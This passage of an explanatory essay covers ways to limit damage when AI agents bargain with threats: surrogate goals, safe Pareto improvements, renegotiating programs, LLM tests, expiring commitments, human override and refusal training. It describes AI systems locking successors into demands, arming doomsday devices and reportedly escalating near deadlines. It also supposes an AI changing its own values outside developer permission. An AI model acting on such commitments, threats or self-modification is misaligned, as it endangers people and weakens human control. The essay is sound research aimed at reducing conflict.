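Arms control is meant to stop governments from automating their threats. Designers could also assume that AI agents will make and receive threats, and build agents that do less damage when bargaining fails.

### Giving threats a harmless target

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) proposes giving an agent an extra goal that its principal doesn't care about. In the paper's example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses his demand and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she survives. People can't easily change their goals like this, but designers might give an AI agent such a surrogate goal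 from the start.

In an earlier example, a target would lose between 0 and 10 by yielding, and a machine punished refusal with a loss of 8. One target in five refused, and targets lost 4.8 on average. If the target instead leaves the decision to an agent that treats the loss of a worthless token as a loss of 8, and the threatener threatens to destroy the token, the agent still refuses one time in five, but the target loses nothing when it does. The average loss falls to 3.2, all of it from concessions. The threatener does exactly as well as before if it loses as much by destroying the token as it did by carrying out the original punishment. If the machine punishes by mistake, it destroys only the token.

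The token protects the real asset only if the threatener is willing to target the token instead. If the agent rated the token at 5, it would refuse the threatener's demands half the time. A threatener who loses 3 by carrying out a threat would then lose more than it gained by threatening the token, and would go back to threatening the real asset. If the agent rates the two equally, the threatener has no reason to prefer the token, so the Effective Altruism Foundation version of Clifton's agenda suggests making the threatener lose slightly less by attacking the token than by attacking the real asset.

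The agent also mustn't concede more often than its principal would. If it rated the token at 10, it would always yield and lose 5 on average, which is worse than having no surrogate goal. The threatener also shouldn't lose much less by attacking the token than by carrying out the original threat. A threatener who would lose 5 by carrying out the original threat has no reason to make it, but would profit from threatening the token if destroying it meant losing only 1. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive.

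It is difficult to design a token that diverts threats from the real asset without attracting new ones when threateners have different, hidden costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. Suppose that attacking the real asset would cost one threatener 3 and another 5, so only the first makes threats. The token must cost less than 3 to destroy to draw the first threatener away from the asset, but at that cost the second starts making threats too.

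Finally, the threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the token. Once the agent does care, it has a reason to keep this secret, because anybody who finds out can threaten the token. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it. If the threatener doesn't believe the announcement, it threatens the original asset and the agent responds as it would have anyway, so little is lost.

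### When carrying out the threat would destroy both sides

Surrogate goals suit extortion that does the threatener little harm. Doomsday threats are different because the threatener's fear of its own destruction discourages it from making them. In the earlier example, where the threatener lost 100 by carrying out the threat, the threat was worthwhile only if fewer than 1 per cent of targets refused. If the threatener lost only 1 by carrying out a harmless substitute, the threat would be worthwhile with up to half of them refusing. To avoid encouraging threats, the threatener's agent would also have to treat the harmless outcome as a disaster.

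Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, show how two sides could arrange this. Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a commission. If both countries have armies, the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first:

| | Bobbesia demands the desert | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands the desert | -3, -3 | 2, 0 |
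| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same except that each gets 1 when both demand the desert, because they can't fight over it. A country that disarms alone gets -5 and its armed neighbour gets 5, so by default both arm.

The two parliaments can do better by telling their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it still meant a loss of 3 for each country. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The commissions then have the same options and use the same payoffs as before, so they should choose the same way. The only difference is that a clash now gives each country a payoff of 1 instead of leading to war.

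The parliaments don't need to predict what the commissions will do, because the change never leaves either country worse off. If each commission demands the desert one time in four, the change prevents a war in one case out of 16 and raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The gain is larger if the commissions would have clashed half the time.

Formally, let G be the original game and G* the game that the principals tell their delegates to play. Let Π(G) be the outcome the delegates reach in G, and uᵢ the real payoff to principal i. Then G* is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, with certainty,

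uᵢ(Π(G*)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i.

To find such improvements, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option when another would be better no matter what the other side does. They also assume that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way.

The second assumption is hard to meet, because the commissions know that no war will follow. Suppose Bobbesia's commission exploits this by always demanding the desert, while Aliceland's still treats a clash as a loss of 3. Aliceland's commission will give way every time, and Aliceland will get 0 instead of 0.75. Each country needs to check how the other's commission really weighs a clash. Both countries must also stay disarmed after one of them loses the desert, which brings back the commitment problem.

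A safe improvement can still leave some fighting. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players bind themselves to pay each other. In its version of Chicken, each player gets -9 in a crash. The players' agreement raises this to an average of -2 through a lottery in which they still crash five times in 12. If they could also bind themselves to destroy 5 units of their own wealth each, they could both swerve and get the same -2. In randomly generated games, the new tools, especially payments, made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did.

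### Why each side might agree

A change that would benefit everyone may still fail if one side expects to lose bargaining power by accepting it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied this problem using programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. Each program works as follows:

1. It has a default strategy, which it plays if the other program can't renegotiate.
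2. If the other program can, it works out what would happen if both played their defaults.
3. If the two programs name the same outcome, and it is at least as good for both sides, they play that instead.
4. Otherwise it plays its default.

In an example from a newer Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda, two AI systems are bargaining over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their default programs would end in doomsday. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both try to seize control without using doomsday devices, a conflict they both prefer to destruction.

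DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate, as long as it is sure that others won't punish it for this. Under similar assumptions, each player also prefers programs that guarantee it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse.

For the territory worth 100, a side's worst efficient outcome is to give up all of it and get 0. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a war worth 40 to each side, but it does rule out one that would leave each side with -100. This means the result applies to the most destructive wars, in which both sides would have done better to surrender. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players with certain beliefs may get no more than the guaranteed minimum.

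The proof has weaknesses. The Center on Long-Term Risk writes that one of the algorithms needs reworking, because it offers a fallback whatever the other side does, which leaves an opponent with little to lose by demanding more. The proof also assumes that the players commit at the same time and can check exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents, but a government facing a neural network could not confidently do either.

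A safety net can also encourage recklessness. An agent that would otherwise demand 50 per cent of a prize might demand 60 because it expects any clash to be harmless. If its rival hasn't joined the arrangement, the higher demand could start a real war. The agenda considers requiring each agent to make the demand it would have made if it had known its rival wouldn't take part. But it would be hard to prove what an agent would have done.

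The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine adding an option under which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if both countries demand it. Aliceland would prefer that arrangement, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one. They argue that a country can accept whichever improvement the other insists on, since in many cases every option is better for both than the risk of war. This gives the more stubborn side an advantage, but a smaller one than it would get from being able to threaten war.

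Surrogate goals could weaken legitimate deterrence between governments. A threat against the token that an agent is designed to value deters the agent but not the government behind it. If the government can overrule its agent, it might attack because the threat no longer targets its own cities. Surrogate goals therefore preserve legitimate deterrence only if governments hand decisions about war to their agents, which conflicts with pledges to keep those decisions under human control. Companies whose agents bargain over contracts could adopt surrogate goals more easily, and those most exposed to extortion have the strongest reason to do so.

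### Tests on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can treat a harmless threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

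The researchers tried explaining the idea in the prompt and training a model on examples. They also tried splitting the task into three prompts. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrites that threat as the ordinary one, and in the third, it makes a decision. The third prompt includes only the ordinary threat, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that the surrogate is harmless.

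Training made responses to the two kinds of threat most alike. The three-prompt method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which a model could save money from burning but nobody was making a threat. In these situations, the three-prompt method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained model. The three-prompt method was therefore less likely to make an agent pursue the surrogate goal when it shouldn't.

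Before adding surrogate goals, the researchers had to correct some odd responses to threats. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. An agent that gives in to pointless threats would be easy to rob, because anyone could make one.

Each model in these experiments only had to decide whether to give in to a threat. No threatener took part, so the experiments don't show whether one would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to target it. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are years behind the best available. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements later, and says that current models mostly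 reason poorly about the subject.

The case for the remaining proposals rests mainly on theory.

### Commitments that can end

Suppose two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a prize before either can see what the other has done. Each commitment could be designed to lapse if the other side has made an incompatible one, but the Center on Long-Term Risk objects that a rival who knows this will demand more and wait for the commitment to lapse. Renegotiation programs are meant to avoid this by keeping the demand and changing only what happens after the demands conflict.

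An expiry date limits how long a machine can do harm. Schelling's black box carries a 1 per cent risk of war each week. If it switched itself off after two weeks unless renewed, an owner who came to regret the threat would face a total risk of about 2 per cent. But a target could stall for two weeks, so expiry weakens compellence. Deterrence suffers less because the owner can keep renewing the commitment, although a rival might attack if the owner missed a renewal. A known deadline might also provoke escalation, as it seemed to with GPT-5.2 in Payne's tournament.

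Human override weakens a threat, but an enormous threat can still work. Suppose the owner would cancel 99 punishments out of 100, and the target loses 1 by giving in and 1,000 if punished. The target should still give in, because it loses 10 on average by refusing. A state that threatens to retaliate for an attack on its homeland can therefore keep a person in charge and remain credible. Override weakens a threat of nuclear war over a distant province more, because the target may be almost certain that the owner would cancel.

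An owner who worries about accidents has good reason to want an override, but a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has less reason to want one, since dead leaders can't use it. Requiring human approval can also backfire. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without permission. If a war had killed everyone who could give permission, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. The Center suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans.

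### Refusing to carry out threats, or to obey them

A developer could train its models to refuse to carry out threats of mass violence. But a blanket refusal would weaken legitimate deterrence as well as extortion, since a model that won't retaliate can't help deter an attack. An exception for self-defence would help, but aggressors often describe their threats as defensive. In the British survey experiments, for example, Putin's threat was meant to protect troops who had already invaded Estonia.

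Companies have legal and commercial reasons to train their models to refuse to take part in destructive threats. A government that wants a doomsday machine would retrain the model or use a simpler program. These refusals would therefore mostly hinder extortionists who depend on a company's model and can't retrain it.

Refusing to give in to threats reduces the incentive to make them. In an earlier example, threats stopped being profitable once 37.5 per cent of targets never gave in. But Baumann points out that this policy harms threateners, which gives them a reason to punish agents for adopting it. They would direct the punishment at something the agent really values. A threatener-neutral surrogate goal gives them no such reason. He suggests adopting one first, so that any punishment for adopting other defences later targets the surrogate goal.

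A state whose agents ignored every threat would also ignore warnings not to invade its neighbours. A policy of refusing threats therefore has to distinguish extortion from legitimate deterrence, and Baumann thinks even telling threats from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult. Agents that expect many threats have the most to gain from refusing, because each refusal may discourage the next threatener. An agent facing a single threat to everything it values has much less to gain, since most of the benefit would go to other potential targets.

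### Limiting what agents can commit to

Hammond and colleagues raised the option of limiting AI agents' power to make commitments. A rule might stop an agent from locking money into a contract that nobody can cancel, building a successor that must carry out a threat, or controlling a weapon that no person can switch off.

The Chicken model shows why such limits are hard to adopt voluntarily. If both drivers have perfect commitment devices, each averages -0.1 in the symmetric equilibrium. If neither has one, both swerve and get 0, so both would gain from a ban. But if only one driver gives up the device, that driver gets -1 and the other gets 1. Choosing whether to give up the device is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each side will want to verify that the other has given up its own. A ban between rival states would face the same verification problems as a pledge of human control.

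A broad limit on commitments would also rule out useful ones, such as promises not to crush a weaker rival and the binding instructions that safe Pareto improvements depend on. A narrower rule could let agents commit to restraint but not to causing harm. The two aren't always easy to separate, because a conditional promise is also a threat. Rules could instead depend on what happens when the condition isn't met. A commitment that only returns both sides to their ordinary dispute is much less dangerous than one that triggers an attack.

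Such a rule would still let human leaders deter attacks, but states that fear a first strike would probably refuse it because they would lose automatic retaliation. Companies that host AI agents could enforce the rule on their own services, and might want to if they were liable for the damage, but they couldn't enforce it on a government that runs its own models.
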